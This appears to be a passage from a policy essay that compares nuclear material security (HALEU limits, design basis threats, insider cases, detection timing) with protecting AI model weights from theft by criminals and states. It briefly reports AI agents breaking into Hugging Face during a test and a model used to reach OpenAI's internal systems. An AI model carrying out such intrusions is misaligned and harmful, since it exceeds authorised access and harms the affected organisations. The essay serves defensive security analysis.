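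The American Nuclear Society (2024), the nuclear industry's professional body, rejected the argument. It replied that research reactors have used HALEU for more than 60 years with no evidence of attempted diversion or misuse, that turning reactor fuel into a weapon would be very difficult and for some fuels impossible, and that the United States should not change an international limit on its own. Cosgrove and Read (2024) also found the argument unconvincing in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*. They want regulators to weigh the risk against the benefits of stronger fuel, and believe a lower limit would do real damage to nuclear technology.

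The point about unilateral action is fair, because suppliers and buyers rely on a common table. The safety record is less persuasive because it comes from reactors that mostly held small amounts, which is the reason Kemp and colleagues give for the old exemption. The society also relies on IAEA safeguards, which do not test a site's guards. The technical disagreement is harder for outsiders to judge, since the best evidence is secret.

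Both sides accepted that the risk deserved study. In January 2025 the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American weapons laboratories, answered the article in a letter to *Science* (republished in NNSA 2025). According to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), she said that the agency was "finalizing plans" to commission a report from the National Academies, and that the risk depends on the type of reactor and on the fuel's enrichment, quantity and form. Lyman, who co-wrote the article, has since examined where a stricter limit should lie. His *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* (2025) notes that projects under development need between hundreds of kilograms and tens of tonnes of the fuel.

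The rules have changed only slightly, mainly through the NRC's 2026 proposal for stricter protection of HALEU against theft. The Department of Energy's new order keeps the 20% enrichment threshold.

The argument for stricter protection of the uranium arose because there will be much more of it, and a single site may soon hold enough for a weapon. The material itself has not changed since 1954. Abundance instead weakens the case for protecting an AI model, because a thief gains less by stealing it as people can download more models of the same ability.

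### When a guarded model stops being special

"Frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models. GPT-4 was at the frontier when OpenAI released it in March 2023. It scores about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of results from many tests. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores about 141. GPT-4 is as capable as it was in 2023, but a criminal would now have little reason to steal its weights.

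Keeping a model's weights secret still has some value after an open model matches its test results. The weights may reveal training techniques, and the secret model may be better at something the tests do not measure. But secrecy can no longer prevent misuse of that level of ability, because anyone can download the open model.

How soon this happens depends on the lag between closed and open-weight models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. For each day, the researchers found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. Because test scores are noisy, they recalculated the index used to compare models many times from random samples of the results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required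 the open model to have the higher best estimate, the lag grew to six months.

Hacking ability matters more for security than general ability does. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of two leading Chinese open models in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about four months behind the frontier on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company's network. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse than GLM-5.2 on the simulated attack. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

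CAISI, the American government's testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model for hacking when it was released, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reports that it did better than GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

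Newer estimates of how far open-weight models trail the closed frontier differ. In October 2026 Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber. On general ability, however, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it appeared on 1 December.

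| Source | Ability compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release, 177 days by 3 December |

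Part of the difference comes from timing. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open model appears and grows by a day every day until the next one, so Kimi's 64 days had become 93 by December. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the lag for Chinese models may also grow to as much as nine months, because the United States has made it harder for their developers to rent chips and American companies have strengthened their defences against distillation.

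These figures probably understate how long secrecy is useful. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, as Epoch AI points out, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. The figures also start from the day a closed model is released, but somebody could steal its weights before then.

### Two rules for lowering a level

A developer could follow a relative rule and lower a model's security level once an equally capable model is public, or follow an absolute rule and keep the level for as long as the model's capabilities are dangerous, regardless of what others have released.

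The nuclear categories are absolute, so a state with 2 kg of plutonium may not reduce its protection because another state has lost some. The spent fuel standard is relative, since its benchmark is the much larger stock of plutonium in civilian spent fuel, but it applies to the plutonium's form rather than to how it is guarded.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, shows how the two rules diverge. This example assumes that Anthropic put the model at SL3 solely because of its hacking ability and would otherwise have protected it at SL2. Anthropic's real ASL-3 standard is mainly a response to biological and chemical weapons. The last column gives the time between a theft in the month shown and the release of GLM-5.2, which AISI found comparable to Opus 4.6 on short tasks.

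| Month in 2026 | What happened | Relative rule | Absolute rule | Thief's head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | The weights exist but customers can't use them | SL3 | SL3 | 5 months |
| February | Anthropic releases the model | SL3 | SL3 | 4 months |
| March | No comparable open model | SL3 | SL3 | 3 months |
| April | Two much stronger closed models appear | SL3 | SL3 | 2 months |
| May | No comparable open model | SL3 | SL3 | 1 month |
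| June | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 | SL2 if short tasks are enough, otherwise SL3 | SL3 | None on short tasks |
| July | AISI publishes its comparison | The same, now with independent evidence | SL3 | The same |
| August | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 but holds back the weights | The same | SL3 | The same |
| October | Epoch AI reports on GLM-5.3 | Stronger case for SL2 | SL3 | Little or none |

The stronger closed models in April and GLM-5.3 in August make no difference under the relative rule, because a thief cannot download them.

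The June case is harder to decide. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but in the network attack it kept pace only up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled. A developer that wanted to save money could cite the short-task result, while a cautious one would wait for a model that matched Opus 4.6 on both. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

The relative rule also has to cover every dangerous ability the model has. GLM-5.2's hacking results don't measure its ability in biology. If Opus 4.6 could give more help with a pathogen than any open model, it would need the stronger protection even if an open model had matched it in hacking.

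The absolute rule avoids these comparisons, but it can require protection that no longer prevents much. Once a comparable open model is available, guarding Opus 4.6 at SL3 does not keep its hacking ability from criminals. It is also unclear when, if ever, the level should fall. For hacking, it might fall once defenders have fixed most of the flaws that a model of this strength can find. Defenders had not done this by late October, when Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders may have no equivalent of a software update against biological weapons made with a model's help.

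The relative rule is therefore the better guide to how much harm a theft would add, provided that the open model matches the guarded one on all the serious dangers. The rule should also count only models whose weights have been published. A rival's poorly guarded model is not a good reason for a developer to relax its own security, because the rival may soon improve its security and because a second poorly guarded model would give thieves another target.

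### What a few months of secrecy are worth

A short lag between guarded and open models weakens the case for expensive security. If an open model will match a guarded one in four months, SL4 protection can delay the spread of that ability by four months at most. That delay seems too short to justify a building that takes years to plan and costs billions.

The comparison is misleading if the developer keeps training new models. Suppose a secure data centre operates for three years and its owner finishes a new model every four months. The data centre then protects nine models in turn, each while nobody can download anything as good, so the owner is paying to stay four months ahead for three years. A short lag is a better reason to move old models out of the most secure facility than to avoid building one.

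Models can also improve a lot in four months. Epoch AI's lag corresponded to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. It warned that its measured lag does not predict how soon open models will make the same jumps.

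The lag before public models match the best closed ones gives defenders time to find and repair flaws with the closed models, before attackers have a model of similar strength without safeguards. Someone who steals the weights shortens that period, and may keep what they gain after it ends. An intelligence service that uses a stolen model to break into a network in March can still be there in June, when an equal model becomes public. A company that uses a stolen model to speed up its research would also keep the results.

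The head start shrinks with every month before the theft, so protection matters most when the model is new. In the example above, a thief gains five months by stealing the model in January but only one by stealing it in May.

### Old weights with new abilities

A model's stored weights do not change, but people learn to get better performance from them. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompting, access to tools and extra fine-tuning. Most improved performance on their target tasks as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. The fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

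A recent example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stages after the first and longest part of training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in Z.ai's own tests the model had the best score of any on CyberGym, a benchmark for work on software flaws. According to Abdullahi's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company considered the improvement serious enough to delay releasing the weights while it finished its safety work.

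A developer that had assessed the base model in June would have underestimated what it could become by August. But the claim about the base model is Z.ai's own, and a thief without the company's training data and staff might not manage the same improvement, though a state with a good AI laboratory might.

Kemp and colleagues argue that controlling material once considered marginal, such as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), has become more important because computer tools for weapon design have spread around the world.

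Better techniques are a stronger reason to keep an absolute rule than to keep a relative one. If the same fine-tuning helps a stolen model and a public one equally, the stolen model still offers nothing extra. It becomes more valuable than the public model only if it improves more with the new technique, for example because it is larger. When an important new technique appears, a developer that has lowered a model's security level should therefore apply it to both that model and the public one and compare them again.

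### What current policies allow

European rules come closest to the relative rule, because the Code of Practice exempts models from its security duty if they are less capable than a public model. Meta's 2025 framework has a similar effect, because its test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and a model that gives no more help than a public one would not meet it.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision, and conclude that relaxing them would not meaningfully add to the danger. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar clause that applied if a rival crossed a capability threshold without equivalent protection. In the current version, Anthropic's commitment to ASL-3 for models that could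 help produce known biological or chemical weapons does not depend on competitors, which brings it close to an absolute rule.

OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's old one are poorly suited to the security of weights because they depend on a rival's safeguards in general. A rival that serves a dangerous model with weak refusals may increase the risk to the public, but a thief still cannot download that model's weights. None of these policies specifies how long a developer should wait before lowering a security level, or how closely an open model has to match the guarded one.

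### Storing retired weights

Developers often keep models after they stop offering them. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Researchers can use old weights to repeat earlier experiments and compare generations of models, and some users would like old models to return.

A retired model is much cheaper to protect than one in daily use. Most of the cost and inconvenience of high security comes from preventing anyone from copying a file that hundreds of employees and thousands of chips must be able to use. Nobody needs to use a retired model every day, so the developer can store the encrypted file on a few disconnected drives in a vault and split the key among several people so that no one person can open it.

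For retired models, the choice between the two rules therefore matters less than it seems. Even if a relative rule would allow weaker protection, offline storage costs so little that a developer has hardly any reason to choose something weaker. The developer does have to find all the other copies first, because moving one copy offline doesn't protect the model if another is still online. Checkpoints, test versions and backups may remain on research machines or with a cloud provider. The search also has to cover fine-tuned versions, especially any that no longer refuse harmful requests.

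The developer can also delete the weights. Nuclear operators have no such option, since disposing of surplus plutonium takes decades and leaves material that still needs protection. Deleting every copy removes the risk of theft but also ends research on the model. Some developers instead publish their old models, as xAI did in August 2025 with Grok 2.5, its best model of the previous year. Publication also ends the expense of keeping the weights secret, but nobody can reverse it if someone later finds a way to make the old model much more dangerous.

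## The attacker that protection is designed to defeat

How strong protection needs to be depends on who will try to defeat it. For nuclear sites, the state describes these attackers in a design basis threat (DBT) and requires operators to plan for them. AI developers have RAND's five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, but each developer decides for itself which tier to prepare for.

### How a state writes a design basis threat

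Paragraphs 3.34 to 3.40 of Revision 5 recommend that states use credible sources to define the threat, pay due attention to insiders and keep the result under review. The IAEA's 2021 guide *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* explains how to do this.

The state first divides the work among its intelligence services, police, armed forces, customs and nuclear regulator. These agencies pool what they know about possible attackers, including groups that have only attacked other kinds of target. They record each group's motives, size, weapons, explosives, vehicles, money and computer skills, as well as whether its members would be willing to die and whether it could get help from inside a site. They also judge how reliable each piece of information is. The guide warns that protection designed only for known threats may fail against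 later ones.

Suppose a country has one plutonium store, and its agencies describe three groups. The first is a band of twelve militants with automatic rifles who have raided an army depot. The second is a smuggling gang that bribes port officials but has never used guns. The third is a protest group that cuts fences to get into the news.

The agencies now screen the list. The protesters have neither the means nor the wish to steal plutonium, so the agencies leave them out and record why. The agencies may not leave out the militants just because the store's guards could already beat them. If they did, the DBT would give the operator no reason to keep those guards.

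Next, the agencies combine similar groups into types of attacker. Each type should be believable as a whole, so the agencies should not give one imaginary group the militants' rifles, the gang's money and a weapon scientist's knowledge unless such a combination could really occur. They then adjust the description for policy reasons. They might assume fifteen militants instead of twelve because the intelligence is uncertain, or decide that defending against a certain weapon would cost too much for the risk it poses. Finally, they adapt the description to the site, for example by adding boats if the store is beside a river. Operators may comment on the draft, but a designated authority makes the final decision.

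As part of this process, the state has to decide which attackers the operator must defeat and which the state will deal with. A company's guards may be able to hold off fifteen men with rifles, but not a battalion. The design basis threat includes only the attackers the operator must defeat. The state has the main responsibility for stronger attackers and needs its own plan for them, although the operator may still help to limit the damage.

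The operator uses the design basis threat (DBT) to work out how its site might be attacked, and designs its protection accordingly. The IAEA recommends that states consider a DBT for theft of Category I material and for sabotage with high radiological consequences. For less dangerous targets, a state can write a representative threat statement, which describes typical attackers in less detail and isn't adapted to a particular site. The regulator turns this statement into a list of required measures, which operators can follow without seeing any intelligence.

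The guide suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, for example, and an earlier one if an attack anywhere changes the state's view of the threat. For emergencies, the state can agree on threat levels in advance, each with extra measures that operators put in place at once. According to the IAEA's *Design basis threat helps strengthen physical protection systems*, a DBT helps make protection effective without overdesigning it and gives every site in a country the same starting point.

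### The American rule and its changes after 2001

The United States publishes an outline of its design basis threats (DBTs) in section 73.1 of its nuclear regulations. *Purpose and scope*, in the government's online edition of federal rules (eCFR), gives the text in force in July 2026. It contains one DBT for sabotage and one for theft of Category I quantities, and the two are almost identical.

The thieves are well trained, possibly by an army, and "willing to kill or be killed". They may attack as one group or several, through one entrance or many. They have automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for land and water. Someone inside may give them information, switch off alarms or join the fighting. The operator must also prepare for an insider acting alone, a bomb in a truck or boat, and a cyber attack.

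The outline doesn't specify the number of attackers or the size of the bomb. Operators receive such details in confidential documents.

Before September 2001, the DBT assumed a much weaker attacker. In the 1990s it consisted of one team of three attackers and an insider who gave them information but took no part in the assault, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Officials assumed that intelligence agencies would detect a larger conspiracy and that terrorists did not want to die. The NRC's main change that decade was to add a vehicle bomb after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. The 11 September attacks involved nearly twenty men in four teams, all prepared to die.

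The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) strengthened the design basis threat through orders to existing licence holders on 29 April 2003. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005) proposed turning those orders into a general rule. By then Congress had told the agency to consider at least twelve factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, threats from water and air, and help from several employees at once. The Federal Register (2007) lists these factors in the notice of the final rule.

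Congress required the NRC to consider these factors but not to adopt them all. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reported that the final rule covers attacks from land, water and the internet but not from the air. The NRC held that the military and aviation security were responsible for stopping a hijacked airliner, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) notes that a separate 2009 rule still requires reactor operators to have procedures for specific aircraft threats and strategies for dealing with fires.

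In a 2006 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC's process for producing the 2003 version was generally logical. But the NRC's threat analysts had sent their draft to the nuclear industry for comment, then removed some of the weapons the industry had objected to. The GAO thought this made it look as if the NRC had based its changes on what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against, rather than on the threat. It recommended that a different office collect the industry's views, and that the NRC set criteria for what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat.

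The NRC openly considers what private guards can be expected to handle when it sets the design basis threat (DBT). In a voting record on the rule, one commissioner described the DBT as the features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend" (NRC). What guards should have to defend against is a legitimate question, but it is different from who might attack. If the same people answer both questions at once, nobody can tell afterwards whether they left out a weapon because terrorists were unlikely to have it or because guards would have trouble stopping it.

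### Attack by an enemy state

Another American rule, section 50.13 of 1967, does not require applicants for reactor licences to protect the plant against attacks and destructive acts by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The rule arose from a dispute over the Turkey Point plant in Florida, where an opponent argued that the design should take account of a possible attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission answered that national defence was the government's job, and a court agreed in 1968.

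The rule applies to reactors and reprocessing plants, but not to the factories that make highly enriched fuel. Even where it applies, guards must still resist attackers who work for a foreign government, because they can't check who the attackers work for during an attack. The DBT describes what attackers can do, so a site must be able to repel anyone with those abilities.

To meet RAND's SL4 or SL5, a private company would need protection against the strongest states, which is close to what section 50.13 excludes. It seems odd to expect a software company to resist a foreign government if it is unreasonable to expect that of a power company.

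There are good reasons to treat the two cases differently. Section 50.13 is mainly about war. A missile strike on a reactor is rare and visible, and armed forces exist to deter or answer it. Spies steal trade secrets in peacetime, hide the theft, and may face no retaliation even if it is discovered. A state that wants plutonium would also normally make its own rather than steal it from an American site, but a state may well prefer stealing a leading AI model to training one.

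American defence contractors are a better precedent. Some of them have to protect sensitive information on their own computers against advanced, persistent attackers, including foreign intelligence services. They follow strict rules in return for contracts, and the government helps with vetting and counterintelligence.

The more useful part of the nuclear arrangement is that someone other than the plant operator is responsible for threats beyond the design basis threat (DBT). When the NRC left airliners out of the DBT, it could point to the air force and airport security. An AI developer that prepares for criminals but not for states has no equivalent, because no agency defends its network. The FBI may warn a company or investigate a break-in, but it will not stop the thieves from taking the weights.

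### RAND's five tiers of attacker

RAND defines each tier by comparing an attacker's operation with one that a certain group of people could carry out, given a certain amount of time and money:

| Tier | Example | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with broad security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, but no access to the developer |
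| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or existing access to the developer |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and break-ins | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

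The budget rises unevenly, tenfold from OC1 to OC2 but a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, and a millionfold across the whole scale. The examples only illustrate the levels, and the definition in terms of people, time and money takes precedence. A criminal group with $10 million and a hundred experts would count as OC4 if it also had comparable infrastructure and legal cover.

Budgets can also mislead because, as RAND points out, a state that has already developed its tools can use them many times, so one more attack costs it much less. An estimate of $500,000 for breaking into a browser, based on the price of a suitable flaw, would be too high for a further attack by such a state.

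RAND's experts scored the 38 attack routes from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation from each tier of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic, SL1-type protection. If a route involved beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, they assumed the company had it. For an attack to succeed, a flaw had to exist, and the attacker had to be able to exploit it and think doing so worth the cost and risk. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained.

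For mixed tiers such as OC3, the score for each attack route reflects whichever attacker is best at it. The score for misusing access is based on a disgruntled engineer, while the score for breaking software might be based on a crime syndicate. The tier therefore looks stronger than any one of its members. RAND also set aside expert scores that contradicted known cases. The experts disagreed especially about side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as a machine's radio emissions, and about how easily attackers could obtain large numbers of unknown software flaws.

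Since a score describes one operation, it understates the danger from attackers who try often. If each of ten independent attempts had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed would be:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

This matters most for OC1 and OC2, because far more people can mount attacks at those levels. States attempt fewer attacks, but each is harder to stop.

### How the tiers differ from a design basis threat

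| | Design basis threat | RAND's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Author | The state, using secret intelligence | A research institute, using interviews and public sources |
| Secrecy | Outline sometimes public, details secret | Public |
| Legal force | Binding on operators where the law requires it | None, unless a law, contract or company policy adopts them |
| Detail | Numbers, weapons, tactics and insiders, often for one site | People, time, money and access, the same for every developer |
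| Choice of attacker | The state decides | The developer decides |
| Review | Regular, and after major events | No fixed schedule |

In the IAEA's terms, RAND's tiers are closer to representative threat statements than to a design basis threat (DBT). They describe typical attackers for a whole industry, and RAND derived a list of security measures from each, so a small company can adopt the SL2 list without hiring an intelligence analyst.

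Publishing the tiers also lets researchers debate whether $1 million is the right figure for a crime syndicate, and lets companies use terms such as OC3 with roughly the same meaning. But the tiers leave out what a particular developer most needs to know, such as whether a foreign intelligence service is trying to place people in its research team. Only a government is likely to know this, and it would not publish it.

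The single scale also hides differences between attackers, because each tier includes all the abilities of the tiers below it, whereas real attackers are strong in some ways and weak in others. An employee with access to the weights may have no budget. A DBT can describe such a person separately, including their access and the limits on what they can do.

### Which attackers company standards cover

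Among AI developers, Anthropic has published the most detailed description of the attackers its security is meant to stop. Its ASL-3 standard, as defined in May 2025, covers politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, ordinary employees, and state hacking campaigns that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, insiders working for a state, and sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights.

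Anthropic left out states on the grounds that testing should confirm that models at this level would not add much to what states can already do. This makes some sense for biological weapons, because ASL-3 is meant for models that help people with basic technical training, and a major state has its own biologists. The argument is weaker if the state might pass the weights on or fail to guard them, and it doesn't apply to a model that a state would want for hacking or research.

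ASL-3's exclusion of sophisticated insiders is harder to justify. Someone with access to the weights might sell them to the criminals or terrorists whom ASL-3 is supposed to stop. The exclusion also means that ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders than SL3 does, despite the similar names.

Other standards are less specific. Google DeepMind's SL2 for biological risks leaves out states, crime syndicates and insiders. xAI and the European Code of Practice refer only to broad groups of attackers, and OpenAI's High standard names none.

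Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similar vagueness when they scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. They argue that a company that doesn't state how much risk it accepts sets the limit implicitly through its choice of safeguards. By the same reasoning, a developer that prepares only for criminals implicitly accepts the risk of theft by a state.

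### Insiders

Insiders are a problem for both nuclear sites and AI developers because much of the security depends on keeping unauthorised people out. The IAEA distinguishes passive insiders, who only supply information, from active ones, who might open a door or steal the material themselves. Active insiders may or may not be violent. An insider may take the job to steal, or turn against the employer years later because of debt, blackmail or resentment.

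The two-person rule is a strong defence if the DBT includes only one insider, but not if it includes two who may cooperate, so it mattered that Congress asked the NRC to consider help from several employees. RAND's tiers don't specify a number of insiders.

Nuclear insiders have done serious harm without being identified. In August 2014, someone at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium drained the turbine's lubricating oil, and the damage kept the reactor shut for months. The person evidently knew which valve to open. Investigators suspected an employee or contractor but never identified the person. No radiation escaped, because the turbine was outside the nuclear part of the plant.

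In the clearest AI case, a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. According to the indictment, he copied text from company files into a notes program on his work laptop, saved it as PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. He took documents rather than model weights, but he needed only his normal access and no special hacking skills.

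On 13 October 2026 the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, in a newer case that has not been proved. He is accused of hiding an audio recorder in toilet paper in an executive conference room. A court filing alleges that he used an AI tool for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. Prosecutors also say that he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

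If the allegations are true, the case would be hard to place on RAND's scale. One employee with a cheap recorder fits OC3, but if he was acting for a foreign government, he might have had a state's resources behind him. The reported charges concern conversations rather than weights, and limits on outgoing data would not have stopped someone from recording them.

Broad access within a company makes such cases worse. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one shared repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it quickly. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared one does not contain model weights,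 and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

### Attackers with AI assistance

RAND's experts scored what attackers could do in 2024. Since then, AI models have become much better at hacking, and many of the people who can use them are amateurs and criminals.

The large jumps in hacking ability that AISI recorded in April 2026 came from closed models, whose developers can cut off customers who misuse them. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got only partway through AISI's simulated network attack, so an amateur relying on it alone would not have completed the attack.

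GLM-5.3 reportedly turned a Firefox security fix into a working attack for roughly $1,000, the entire budget of an OC1 operation. RAND's 38 routes include attacks on software that its owner has not yet updated. An amateur who could not have written such an attack in 2024 may now be able to produce this single step of an operation by paying for computing time.

In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, then used that access to reach some of the company's internal systems, including the shared code repository. A team of three is closer in size to OC2 than to OC3, which assumes ten professionals. But the three were specialists, and nobody has shown how far they would have got without the model. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no human attacker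 directing them.

These cases suggest that fewer people can now do more, though none of them involved the theft of a leading model's weights. RAND's definitions allow for this in principle, because an operation belongs to a tier if it is comparable to what the team in the definition could do. An amateur whose AI tools make him as effective as ten professionals therefore counts as OC3. But there are then many more OC3 attackers than before. A developer that prepared for OC2 because it thought no crime syndicate was interested in it may face OC3 attacks from people it had dismissed as amateurs.

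RAND describes the OC3 attacker as "ten experienced professionals," who now have AI tools. If the phrase means ten people with the tools of 2026, OC3 is stronger than it was in 2024, and the SL3 measures may no longer stop it. If it means people with the tools of 2024, OC3 stays fixed, but fewer real attackers resemble it. RAND will have to choose one meaning when it revises the scale. Current tools seem the better choice, because a developer needs to stop the attackers it actually faces, but RAND would then have to revise the measures as well.

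A design basis threat (DBT) would also go out of date, but the nuclear system has a procedure for updating it. A review every 12 to 18 months may be frequent enough for rifles and truck bombs. But if open models trail the best closed ones by about six months in hacking, an ability only leading companies have at one review could be available to everyone by the next. For AI developers, the release of a model with much stronger hacking skills should trigger a review, as a terrorist attack does for nuclear sites.

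### A threat description from the government

Nevo wants American intelligence agencies to collect information on state threats to AI systems, send developers regular and emergency reports, and speed up security clearances for key staff. This would supply most of the information needed to write a binding design basis threat (DBT), though he does not call for one. The government could then require developers of the most dangerous models to plan for the attackers described in the DBT. The Department of Defense could make this a condition of its contracts through the security framework it has to write for its AI suppliers.

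The main argument for a government DBT is the same as in the nuclear case. An intelligence service knows more than a company about who is trying to steal the weights, and it doesn't have to pay for the defences. The companies' record partly supports this argument. Reuters reports that OpenAI employees warned management about weak security before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, and some came away thinking that keeping pace with competitors mattered more to the company. In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure. The company says it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states.

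A common DBT would also make it harder for a developer to gain an advantage by assuming a weak attacker. Developers could still choose different measures, but they would have to show that those measures worked against the same attacker.

The objections are serious. American regulators needed more than five years after September 2001 to finish a new public rule, and AI hacking ability could change greatly in that time. The NRC issued its 2003 orders faster because it already licensed every reactor and could change the license conditions, but no American agency licenses AI developers.

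Keeping the design basis threat (DBT) secret would cause more problems for AI developers than it does for nuclear sites. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens who could not get a clearance, so some of the engineers building the defences might not be allowed to read it. Other governments would find a secret DBT hard to trust, and developers that work in several countries could receive conflicting ones. Some governments might include foreign spies in the DBT but leave out their own intelligence services, which may also want the weights.

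The industry would probably influence the result. A few companies have most of the expertise, and they would tell the government, sometimes correctly, that certain defences were impractical. The GAO's criticism of the NRC shows how industry influence can affect a DBT even when the regulator has decades of experience. If the government responded by leaving the strongest states out of the DBT, it would officially approve a standard that didn't cover the most likely thieves of the most valuable models.

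Defining the threat is also only one part of regulation. RAND's study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries identified four elements that compliance depends on: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. A DBT would help with the requirements but would not replace the other three.

A modest version could avoid some of these problems. The government could publish an outline of the threat, as it does in section 73.1, and use RAND's tiers as a common vocabulary. It could give the secret details to cleared staff at each developer and update those details by order when a new model or an attack changes the threat. Smaller developers could follow a fixed list of measures, much as operators with less dangerous nuclear material do.

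The outline should also specify who is responsible for stopping attackers above the line. If the government decides that no company can be expected to defeat an OC5 operation, it has to provide another defence, such as a secure government site for the most dangerous models or intelligence officers assigned to the developer. Otherwise, nobody would be responsible for stopping these attackers.

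## Detection, delay and recovery when the stolen thing is a copy

A nuclear site's walls only have to hold until the guards arrive, and if thieves get away with plutonium anyway, the police can still find it. An AI developer can also slow thieves down by limiting how fast data leaves its network, but if a complete copy of the weights gets out, the developer can never be sure of getting it back.

### When an alarm comes early enough

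Security engineers compare the time thieves still need to finish with the time guards need to check an alarm, pass on the message and get into position. An alarm is useful only if the guards need less time than the thieves. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course, calls this the principle of timely detection. The critical detection point is the last point on the thieves' route where an alarm would still be early enough.

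The chapter uses three measures:

- **Probability of interruption** is the chance that the system detects the attackers at or before the critical detection point, so that the guards can confront them in time.
- **Probability of neutralisation** is the chance that the guards, having arrived in time, then kill or capture the attackers or drive them off.
- **System effectiveness** is the product of the two.

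In the following invented example, thieves try to steal plutonium from a strong room, and the guards need 240 seconds to respond. Any alarm sounds at the start of a step.

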